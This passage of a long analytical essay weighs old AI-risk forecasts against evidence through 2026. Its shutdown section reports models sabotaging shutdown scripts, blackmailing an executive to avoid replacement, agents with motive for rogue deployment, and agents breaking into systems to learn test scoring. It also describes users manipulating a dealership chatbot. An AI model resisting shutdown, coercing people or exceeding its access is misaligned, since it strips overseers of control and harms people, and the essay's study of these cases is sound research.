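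The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report in 2019, illustrated the idea with the human body, which can run, lift and fight. Engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as three separate machines, and each does its job better than a body can. He thought a future service that ran presidential campaigns could no more design a rocket than Photoshop could run a spreadsheet. But he doubted that services could cover everything. Someone planning for a nuclear attack has almost no past cases to learn from and has to rely on common sense picked up in thousands of other situations. And if services worked less well than a general agent, someone would be under pressure to build the agent.

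Drexler was less reassuring than Szabo. He wrote that good AI services would make a dangerous general agent easier to build, and that someone probably would build one unless people prevented it. He also wrote that no sharp line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He worried that criminals would misuse services and that several services working together might start to behave like an agent. He hoped that by the time a dangerous agent appeared, people would have very capable services to help them contain it.

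In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialized services running on specialized systems, whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought developers would give such models narrow roles.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) have since revived the case for specialization in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They question whether people are truly general and call general intelligence a flawed way to describe where AI is going. They may be right about the term, but the catastrophe argument requires only a machine that is about as general as people are. An adaptable machine that could learn any specialty to a superhuman level would pose the same problem, whether or not it is called general.

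### When only the tools get faster

Someone using a set of specialized tools still has to decide which tool to use next, give it the right problem and check that the results fit together. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the effect of this kind of bottleneck in 1967, when he was asking how much a computer gains from extra processors. If tools do a share *p* of the work and become *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

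1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In a hypothetical engineering project that takes 100 hours, specialized programs account for 80 hours and people spend the other 20 coordinating. The table shows the effect of speeding up the programs, first with the same people coordinating, and then with a machine that coordinates ten times as fast.

| Speed of the specialized tools | Total time, people coordinating | Total time, machine coordinating |
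|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 100 hours | 82 hours |
| 10 times faster | 28 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Unlimited | 20 hours | 2 hours |

The project takes at least 20 hours as long as people coordinate it, however fast the tools become. Automating the coordination saves 18 hours regardless of tool speed. That is 18 percent of the project's time with today's tools, but 87 percent with tools 100 times faster. The better specialized tools become, the more a company gains by replacing the people who direct them. So if Szabo's premise holds, there will be demand for the kind of machine he thought nobody would want.

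When a critic in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a general AI could choose the right specialized program for each job, Szabo replied that choosing is itself a specialty. Someone who is good at choosing algorithms in one field may be bad at it in another, and he expected markets to pick the choosers, as they do now. Specialized choosers work for routine jobs, such as assigning orders to warehouse robots, where every order looks much like the last one. They work less well for a new project, where the coordinator has to know a little about everything involved. Competition between products can show which laboratory software is best over several months, but that is too slow for deciding what to do this afternoon about a surprising test result.

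Amdahl's formula doesn't imply that the coordinator must be a single machine, or one with long-term goals. The benefit of automating coordination also depends on how much of the job it takes up. If coordination is only 1 percent of a job, better tools can still speed the job up nearly a hundredfold while people stay in charge. Developers have started using language models as coordinators, including for robots, and they didn't first have to make these models better than the specialized tools.

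### A contest model and its successor

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary school students. It has six problems, each worth up to 100 points, and contestants can submit up to 50 solutions to each. It's a good test for comparing narrow and general systems because a computer grades every answer.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared three of OpenAI's own systems. The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason at length. The second, o1-ioi, was o1 with extra training on programming problems and a hand-designed contest strategy. It split every problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising solutions. The third, o3, was a later general model with no hand-designed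 contest strategy.

Specialization helped. On CodeForces, a website that gives programmers chess-style ratings, o1 scored 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the full strategy to 2214. At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the human contestants. With 50 submissions chosen at random, it would have scored about 156.

But o3 did much better, with a CodeForces rating of 2724 and 395.64 points on the same olympiad problems, above the gold medal cutoff of about 360. It wrote only about a thousand programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned its own checking method. It would write a slow but simple program for a problem and compare that program's answers with those of the fast program intended for submission.

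The result shows how quickly a specialized system can become obsolete. Within months, the company's next general model had made months of contest engineering unnecessary. Because o3 was newer and had more training, the result doesn't show that general training beats specialized training at equal cost.

The newest comparison is more favorable to specialists. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, at the chip maker NVIDIA, trained a small general model and a large one on programming problems from past contests and online platforms. They then tested them, along with other general models, on the 2025 olympiad. These are the average shares of the available points with one attempt:

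| Model | Share of points |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's small model, before contest training | 21.7% |
| The small model, after contest training | 48.5% |
| NVIDIA's large model, before contest training | 45.5% |
| The large model, after contest training | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model | 55.3% |
| GLM 5.2, a general model | 66.0% |

Contest training more than doubled the small model's score but helped the large model far less. The small model uses about 3 billion weights at a time, compared with 55 billion for the large model without contest training, so its improvement is good evidence that specialization saves money. Two general models still did better than either contest-trained model.

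Ficek and colleagues next built a system specifically for the 2026 olympiad, using a version of the large model that revised its programs after seeing how earlier submissions had scored. The system had the same time limit, submission limit and internet restrictions as the contestants, but it was an unofficial entry that the organizers did not supervise. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The researchers believe it was the first AI system to outscore every human contestant on an olympiad's problems.

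That is a win for a narrow system, but the system started as a general model and learned from 477,642 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general model. A year earlier, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had reached the gold medal level by adding a contest search method to a general model from OpenAI. In programming contests, then, the specialists that do best are general models with added training or search.

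### Bankers, doctors and exam questions

*Generalist large language models in a specialized world* describes a once-common belief among AI developers that a model trained on one field's texts would invariably beat a general one. Bloomberg acted on this belief in 2023 by training BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, on text that was about half financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, which had no special financial training. On a test about company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76 percent of the questions correctly and BloombergGPT about 43 percent. BloombergGPT did better at picking out the names of people and companies. GPT-4 was probably a much larger model, so again the comparison was not at equal cost.

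In medicine, a general model also outscored a specialized one. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method for getting better medical answers from a general model without retraining it. For each question, Medprompt finds similar solved examples and has the model write out its reasoning. It then repeats the question with the answer choices in a different order and combines the results. In late 2023, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2 percent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's medically trained Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5 percent.

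In medicine, where doctors can now choose among commercial products, the comparison is publicly disputed. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested two popular medical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against leading general models. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports on the version published in June 2026, which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These general models beat both medical assistants on two standard sets of questions. Reviewers objected that general models had seen the answers to such questions in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on ones doctors had asked. Three doctors judged the answers without knowing which system had written each one, and they also preferred the general models.

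OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had wanted access to its system to build a competing product, while the lead researcher said his team had disclosed its interests properly. A later study found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the doctors who judged the answers. The blind test on real questions is the best evidence here. However, Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, pointed out that general models write more fluently, which may have won them some votes. Nobody has shown that either kind of system makes patients healthier.

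Other medical tests suggest that narrow and general models have different strengths. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma, a fairly small model that Google trained for medicine, beat nearly all the general models at sorting cases into specific disorders and did very well on factual multiple-choice questions. It did worse on open-ended work, scoring 81.7 percent on treatment plans, while the best general models reached about 96 percent on tasks of this kind. One doctor in Spichak's article similarly looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

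None of these studies isolates the effect of specialization. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it warns against concluding that medical training is useless. The models also differed in age, size and overall ability, and general models usually have much larger development budgets than medical ones.

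### Hurricanes, proteins and chess

The best examples supporting Szabo have little to do with language. In June 2025 DeepMind released a model that only forecasts tropical cyclones. DeepMind trained it on decades of weather records and data about nearly 5,000 past storms, and it produces 50 possible tracks for a storm up to 15 days ahead. In DeepMind's tests, its five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometers closer to the storm's real position than those of the leading European physics-based system. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center started using it that season. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami calculated that its five-day forecasts in the Atlantic were off by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US government's main global model.

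DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, its predictions were typically accurate to about the width of an atom, which solved much of a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The network has about 93 million weights, and GPT-3 has about 2,000 times as many.

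In chess, a narrow system was far better than general ones in 2025. That August, o3 won a tournament between eight general language models. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at a rating of about 1200, a casual player's level. Stockfish, a free chess engine that runs on a laptop, is rated above 3,500. Newer general models probably play much better, but someone who only wants the best move has no reason to pay for one.

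Small systems also have an advantage in routine office work. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that sorts patients' messages by what they want, such as a prescription refill. It beat a general model with 7 billion weights and a larger medical model. Only the small model had trained on that hospital's own messages, which made the comparison uneven, but a hospital choosing software would be comparing models on the same terms. For medical images, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models. Its smallest version cost one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison.

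These examples refute the claim that general models will replace all other systems. But a general model can add a narrow system's ability to its own by using that system. It doesn't need to play chess well if it can open Stockfish and copy its moves, just as a meteorologist doesn't need to solve the equations of the atmosphere by hand.

### Where each kind wins

Much of the pattern comes down to how often someone needs a task done. A narrow system costs money to build, after which each use is cheap. It pays for itself after

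*N* = *F* ÷ (*g* − *n*)

uses, where *F* is the cost of building it, *g* is what the general model costs per use and *n* is what the narrow one costs. Suppose a message sorter costs $50,000 to build, a general model charges one cent a message and the sorter costs one five-hundredth of that. Then *N* is about 5 million messages. A national hospital chain would reach that quickly, but a village clinic never would. The clinic will use the general model even though it's more expensive per message and perhaps slightly worse.

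Adam Smith wrote that the size of the market limits the division of labor, so a remote farmer has to be his own butcher, baker and brewer. Szabo used Smith to argue that specialization would keep growing along with the market for software, and it has. But many things people want from a computer come up only once, like a question about a particular lease, and no market will ever be large enough to support a separate program for each of them.

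Training data matters too. The general models had read a huge amount about hurricanes and proteins, but good predictions depend on details in pressure readings and laboratory measurements, which make up little of ordinary text. Chess shows that the difference comes mainly from the training rather than the type of network. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on 10 million chess games that Stockfish had scored. It had only 270 million weights and didn't search ahead, but it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

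Specialized models also do best when the task stays the same and has a clear score. The hurricane model receives the same kind of data every day and has to answer the same question. General models do better when the job includes working out what the question is.

A single piece of work often contains some tasks that a narrow system can do and others that need a general one. Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA examined three open-source agent programs in 2025 and estimated that small specialized models could handle between 40 and 70 percent of the requests they sent to large general models. Companies that want to save money will probably make such replacements. By Amdahl's reasoning, the remaining requests, which need a general model, will then limit how fast the whole system can run.

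### One model sold as many tools

Many of the separate AI tools sold in 2026 for drafting contracts, answering customers' complaints, writing advertisements and tutoring children send their requests to the same few general models, with instructions to stick to one subject. Looking only at the products for sale might therefore make Szabo's prediction seem more accurate than it was.

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in California put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about cars. Visitors soon got it to write computer programs, and one got it to agree to sell him a large SUV for one dollar. The dealer had bought a narrow product, but it ran on a general model from OpenAI. The hurricane model could not have made either mistake because it does not generate text.

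Narrow products can be popular without reducing demand for general models, and their sales may help pay for training the next general model. Direct demand for general models is also very high. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, a general product built on a general model.

Narrow products built on a general model offer some safety. A translation tool without access to email can't send any, even if the model behind it could use an email account. But this protection depends on the developer's restrictions, which a mistake or a clever user can undo, and the company that trained the model can use it without them. A dangerous flaw in the model may also affect every product built on it at once, whereas separately built programs would be much less likely to fail together.

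### What remains of the economic argument

The premise that narrow systems are cheaper and better than general ones held in a weaker form. It is true of tasks that stay the same, come up very often, have a clear score and depend on data that ordinary text doesn't contain, but not of tasks that are rare or loosely defined. A narrow system built for a language task can also lose its lead when the next general model comes out. Hanson's premise about content also held in a weaker form. Knowledge mattered more than ingenious design, but people didn't have to enter it by hand, and one network could hold a great deal of it.

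The argument was reassuring only if nobody would want a general machine, and that further premise failed. The narrow systems still in use don't restore the reassurance, because a general machine can use them as tools. A few are also dangerous without a general machine. For example, software that designs useful proteins might help someone design a toxin.

The case for specialization is still useful as advice, which is the best way to read Drexler's proposal. A water company can choose a controller that only adjusts valves, even if a general agent would be slightly more convenient, and a government can require that choice. It is still unclear whether a collection of limited services could do everything people want from general agents, but companies are already selling the agents, so the services won't prevail through market competition alone.

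An experiment could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Researchers could give several teams the same specialized tools and a series of unfamiliar projects, such as designing a pump for an unusual liquid. People would coordinate the tools in some teams, a prewritten program in others, and a general model in the rest. If the prewritten program matched the general model on cost, speed and errors, Szabo would be right that coordination is just another specialty. The projects would have to be new to everyone, including the programmers, because it is easy to write a good coordinator for a job that somebody has already done.

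## The alarmists' premises under the same test

The alarmists made predictions too, and several directly contradicted what skeptics had predicted. The two sides disagreed about how suddenly machines would improve, how engineers would build them, what the machines would try to do and when they would arrive.

### A brain in a basement

Yudkowsky expected that within weeks or even hours, one AI would become far smarter than anything else in the world and start producing inventions that would have taken people decades. He called this "foom." In late 2008, he and Hanson argued about whether a single project could leap ahead like this or the whole economy would speed up together.

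Yudkowsky thought AI researchers lacked insights, not computing power. He thought perhaps ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the programs of the day from human-level AI. He guessed that the right program could match a human mind on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. He therefore thought a small team working in a basement could find the last insight, and that its machine could then rewrite itself without needing more hardware. He also expected the improvements to stay inside that machine, because AI systems had such different designs that one could hardly use what another had learned.

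Hanson thought that powerful insights were rare and that most tools needed thousands of small improvements from many builders and users. New technologies start out in a confusing variety of designs and then settle on a few, and people can then share improvements easily. He expected AI to do the same. In his view, AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously".

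In 2023 a LessWrong contributor went through about 700 pages of the debate and its sequels and asked, for each prediction, which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Yudkowsky won on two points: Cyc was a dead end, and AI was arriving before anyone could scan a human brain and run it on a computer. Hanson won on three: designs had converged, improvements spread easily from one system to another, and computing power mattered enormously. The contributor concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better.

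Commenters disagreed with several of these calls. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Another thought that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped AI researchers more than sending today's chips. Yudkowsky had counted GPT-3 in his favor because it handled many subjects with one simple design, whereas he understood Hanson to expect a separate effort for each. But the contributor searched the debate for a clear prediction of this kind and found none.

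Hanson's case about sharing is stronger than the commenter allowed. Companies do retrain their models, but they use the same published methods. Google researchers invented the transformer, and within a few years all of the company's main competitors had built products on it.

Hanson was also right about computing power. A good desktop computer in 2008 could do perhaps 50 billion operations a second. At that speed, repeating Grok 4's training would take

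(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (5 × 10¹⁰) = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Yudkowsky was estimating what it would take to run a finished mind, not to train one, and he had in mind a program that nobody yet knows how to write. Strictly speaking, then, the calculation doesn't refute him. But the projects that led the field were the ones that could afford enormous numbers of chips, and none of them was in a basement.

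### Three months behind

If one project were leaving the rest of the world behind, its competitors should take longer and longer to catch up. Open-weight models are a useful comparison because people outside the leading companies can download them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

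The gap has no obvious upward trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. No single company has monopolized the frontier either. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

A lag in days does not show how much more the leader can do, which also depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) contains a second estimate, based on METR's time horizons, of about 4.4 months. The horizons of closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months, so at any given date the best closed model could handle tasks

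2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one could. Kinniment and colleagues later found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, a lag of 93 days means tasks about 1.8 times as long. So even if the lag has shrunk, the leader's advantage in ability may not have.

This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because a short lag is harmless only while progress is fairly slow. If some ability doubled every week, a developer 93 days behind the leader would trail by a factor of about 10,000.

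Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Competitors can study a model and train their own on its answers only after its release. A company about to make a leap would therefore have good reason to keep its best model private, so the gap between public models might be least informative at that point.

The evidence up to 2026 therefore counts against a leap by a small project and supports Hanson's view that progress spreads, although progress has spread less widely than he expected. A handful of very rich companies lead, and everyone else follows a few months later.

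### Research that speeds itself up

The idea of an intelligence explosion depends on AI improving AI research, and in 2026 METR had an unusual chance to look for this. Between August 12 and October 29, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power, staff and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the study, which also included about 15 interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design.

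The main measure was a version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how the researchers do the analysis. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reasonable alternatives gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one:

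1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Most of the tasks also had clear right answers, unlike many research problems.

Other measurements are mixed. Epoch AI found that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time developers began training models to reason at length. But on one test, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the whole record best.

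Still, one development that Good predicted in 1965 has probably begun, at least in a mild form, though it has not gone as far as he imagined. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that no AI system could yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and that such a system was not inevitable.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that people who expect runaway self-improvement have far too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He pointed out that good ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, keeping Moore's law going in the 2010s took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research can also be held up by its slowest part, such as experiments that take a fixed amount of time however clever the experimenter is. And better inputs often bring disappointing results. A chess program, for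 example, needs many times more computing power for each equal gain in rating.

His first point can be put in terms of a single number, *r*. Suppose that when the total research ever done on AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles *r* times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient means twice as much research per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

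2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next three go like this:

| Value of *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Self-improvement slows down if *r* is below 1, as Thorstad expects, and speeds up if *r* is above 1, until it reaches some limit that the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of chips. This threshold plays the same role as *k* = 1 in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

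METR's results weaken Thorstad's case without settling it. He could once call the feedback purely hypothetical, but there is now evidence of it at a real company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But a company that gives all its researchers a capable assistant will speed up once, whatever the value of *r*. Showing that *r* is above 1 would require the company's pace to keep rising for several rounds without new hires or extra chips.

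Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Thorstad disputes that the acceleration will compound. His doubts about the long run could prove correct even if an explosion happens, since it might run out of good ideas only far above human ability.

Brooks predicted in Zorpette and Horgan's 2008 report that the singularity would be "a period, not an event", with machines getting smarter from one generation to the next. This describes the years since 2012 well, but it is less informative about what happens once AI does most of the research, when Yudkowsky expected the leap.

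Gradual progress was supposed to give people time to notice trouble, but they may still notice it late. Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning that AI was taking over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed that threshold.

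### Yudkowsky also wanted understanding first

Yudkowsky came close to Allen and Greaves's view that understanding had to come first, but he drew the opposite practical conclusion. He wanted to find the theory, and he thought researchers who tried to do without it were fooling themselves.

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts a conversation with a man who asks whether Yudkowsky uses neural networks. Yudkowsky answers, "I think emphatically not." The man thinks it wonderful that networks solve problems without anyone knowing how, but Yudkowsky tells him, "If you don't know how your AI works, that is not good."

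He then listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding it. He conceded that two would work eventually: copying a brain in enough detail, and evolving an intelligence on an immense computer. He made no such concession for the other three, which were waiting for the internet to become intelligent, typing in a huge number of common-sense facts, and buying a supercomputer that matched the brain's speed to run the most advanced neural network algorithms. The last of these is the closest of the five to what companies later did, though it left out the enormous amount of training data.

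His defenders argue, with some justification, that he was attacking bad reasoning rather than the networks themselves. In another post from the same period, he explained backpropagation clearly and said that thirty years without real AI proved nothing about neural networks. He objected that people treated a useful piece of calculus as a revolution, and that resembling a brain in one respect does not make a program intelligent. All of this was fair, but he also told his readers that without insight, hopes for AI tend to be unjustified, and anyone who believed him would have been astonished by GPT-3.

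Some of his readers saw the weakness at the time. One commented in 2008 that AI might need a lot of parameter tweaking that nobody understood. Hanson, responding to the original post, asked how often great insights come along and how many AI would need. When MinibearRex reposted the essay on LessWrong in 2012, another reader replied that machine learning already produced programs that outperformed the alternatives even though people didn't understand them.

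Yudkowsky's other reason for wanting to understand AI was safety, and that reason has held up much better. He told the man in the conversation that even if blind methods produced an AI, nobody could predict that it would turn out well. This is too strong as stated, because developers can now predict a good deal by testing. But GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research surprised even the company that trained it.

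So his premise about how to build AI failed for the same reason Allen and Greaves's did, but his premise about predicting its behavior held in a weaker form.

### Would a machine resist being switched off?

The alarmists' best-known reason for thinking that capable machines would cause trouble came from a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro on what he called basic AI drives. He argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal from being changed, unless its designers take care to prevent this. His example was a robot built only to play good chess. Such a robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't win games while it is off, and to get more computers, since they would help it play better.

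The reasoning does not require an instinct for survival. Suppose a machine puts a value *V* on finishing its task, and there is a probability *p* that someone will stop it first. If interfering with the off switch always works and has a cost *c*, the machine gains by interfering whenever

*p* × *V* > *c*

Designers can raise *c*, for instance by making interference hard or likely to be detected. They can also make the machine value being stopped when people want to stop it, which removes the conflict.

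Pinker (2015) thought this line of worry confused intelligence with ambition. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goals come from elsewhere. Natural selection shaped the brains of people who want to dominate others, but an AI has no such history. Pinker suggested that those who imagined conquering robots were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

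Pinker was right that intelligence does not by itself include a wish to dominate. Most alarmists agreed, and Omohundro's chess robot has no such wish. But Pinker's definition of intelligence also supports Omohundro's argument, because disabling an off switch can be a new means to a goal. Pinker's answer to this risk was that engineers would build in safeguards with the same common sense they apply to table saws. He thought they would have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". His reassurance therefore depended partly on a forecast of slow progress, which was wrong.

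In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested Omohundro's idea on real models. They gave each model easy math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could find the shutdown program and edit it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

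Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply confused, since they had been told both to finish the problems and to accept being shut down. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an instruction that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the sabotage stopped completely. This is good evidence that the models had no strong desire to stay running. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro, who had said only that a system would resist being stopped if this got in the way of its goal. The new instruction removed that conflict by making obeying the shutdown the more important goal.

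In a second experiment from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had 16 models from several companies handle email at an invented firm. In one version, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80 percent or more. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, the blackmail essentially stopped.

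The setup was contrived, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 had to say whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time when it said yes and 7 percent when it said it was probably in a test. A skeptic therefore can't easily dismiss the result as playacting.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model that its replacement would have the same goals, so the work would continue without it. A model that valued only the work should have accepted being replaced, but some models still resorted to blackmail, which Omohundro's argument doesn't explain. They may have learned from human writing how a threatened person, or a robot in a story, is supposed to act. Pinker had attributed the urge to dominate to human evolution, but he did not consider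 that engineers would train machines on human writing.

For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It wanted to know whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. Having a motive doesn't mean agents will act on it, but that summer OpenAI's agents did break into another company's systems, apparently to learn how a test was scored. This is close to what Omohundro's chess robot would do.

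Omohundro's premise held in a weaker form. Models sometimes resist shutdown or gain access they shouldn't have when this helps with a task, but clear instructions can prevent it in simple cases. He expected these tendencies in systems that pursue a goal consistently, and current models often don't. Nobody knows whether more capable models will be easier to instruct or will pursue their goals more persistently.

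### Forecasts with dates

Good made one of the earliest predictions that can be checked, and he was wrong by a wide margin. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Moravec did better by predicting something narrower. According to Vinge's summary in Zorpette and Horgan, Moravec predicted in 1988 that hardware able to support roughly human performance would exist by 2010. He estimated the brain's speed at about 10 trillion operations a second. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that in 2002, and by late 2010 the world's fastest supercomputer was more than 200 times faster than his estimate. The forecast would have held even with the figure of 100 trillion in Scientific American's version of his later views.

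Nobody yet knows whether either number is right for the brain. Hardware alone was not enough, since no machine in 2010 could hold a sensible conversation. Anyone who used the forecast to predict when human-level AI would arrive would have picked too early a date, though Vinge had warned that software would lag behind hardware.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2008 he stood by the later date, which is still ahead. He thought it might come from AI, from people working closely with computers, from drugs or other changes to the brain, from humanity and its networks acting together, or from a world full of tiny connected processors. AI has advanced far faster than the other routes. Machines already outdo nearly everyone at mathematics and programming, but they still can't reliably load a dishwasher or learn a job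 over several months. Brooks, writing in the same 2008 issue as Vinge, strongly suspected that truly humanlike AI would not arrive before 2030, so both forecasts can be checked at about the same time.

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, when he expected a computer to pass the Turing test. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass by the end of 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations would not have met this much stricter standard. No one has yet run the full contest, but Kurzweil's date, which many experts thought absurd when he proposed it, now looks quite reasonable.

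All these men were guessing from hardware trends, and some of their success may be luck, but their predicted dates have been much more accurate than the skeptics'. As late as 2017, Hanson wrote that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

Brooks also predicted that people would probably merge with their machines before anyone built a stand-alone superhuman intelligence, and so would always stay ahead of it. Brain implants have improved a great deal since then. In 2023, two research teams decoded the signals for speech in paralyzed women's brains, letting them communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute. This is a major gain for patients, but it is only about half the speed of ordinary talking, and it doesn't make anyone smarter.

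Stand-alone machines have proved theorems that no person had proved. Full superhuman intelligence has not arrived, so people could still merge with machines first, although that seems unlikely. Brooks's reassurance depended on the promise that people would always stay a step ahead, which has already failed in mathematics.

### Verdicts and two kinds of error

| Premise | Held by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
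| A small project could leap past the world | Yudkowsky | Failed for small projects, still open for large ones |
| Progress spreads over many builders | Hanson | Held in a weaker form |
| Machines reach and pass human level gradually | Brooks | Still open, though true so far |
| Self-improvement will not run away | Thorstad | Still open |
| Builders must understand intelligence first | Yudkowsky | Failed |
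| Most goals give a machine reasons to protect itself and gain resources | Omohundro | Held in a weaker form |
| Intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate | Pinker | Held |
| Hardware would match the brain by 2010 | Moravec | Held, on his estimate of the brain |
| Superhuman intelligence by 2030 | Vinge | Still open |
| A computer passes a strict Turing test by 2029 | Kurzweil | Still open |
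| People stay ahead by merging with machines | Brooks | Failed |

The skeptics' worst errors were about what machines would be able to do and how soon. They noticed real obstacles, such as clumsy robots, brittle programs and our limited understanding of the brain, and assumed that engineers would have to remove each one before going further, but engineers made progress without removing most of them.

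The alarmists were more often wrong about how advanced AI would be built. Yudkowsky imagined a few brilliant people writing an elegant program on modest hardware. The leading systems came from large companies, which used huge data centers to train networks that nobody fully understands. Watching for a secret breakthrough by a small group would have been the wrong way to prepare.

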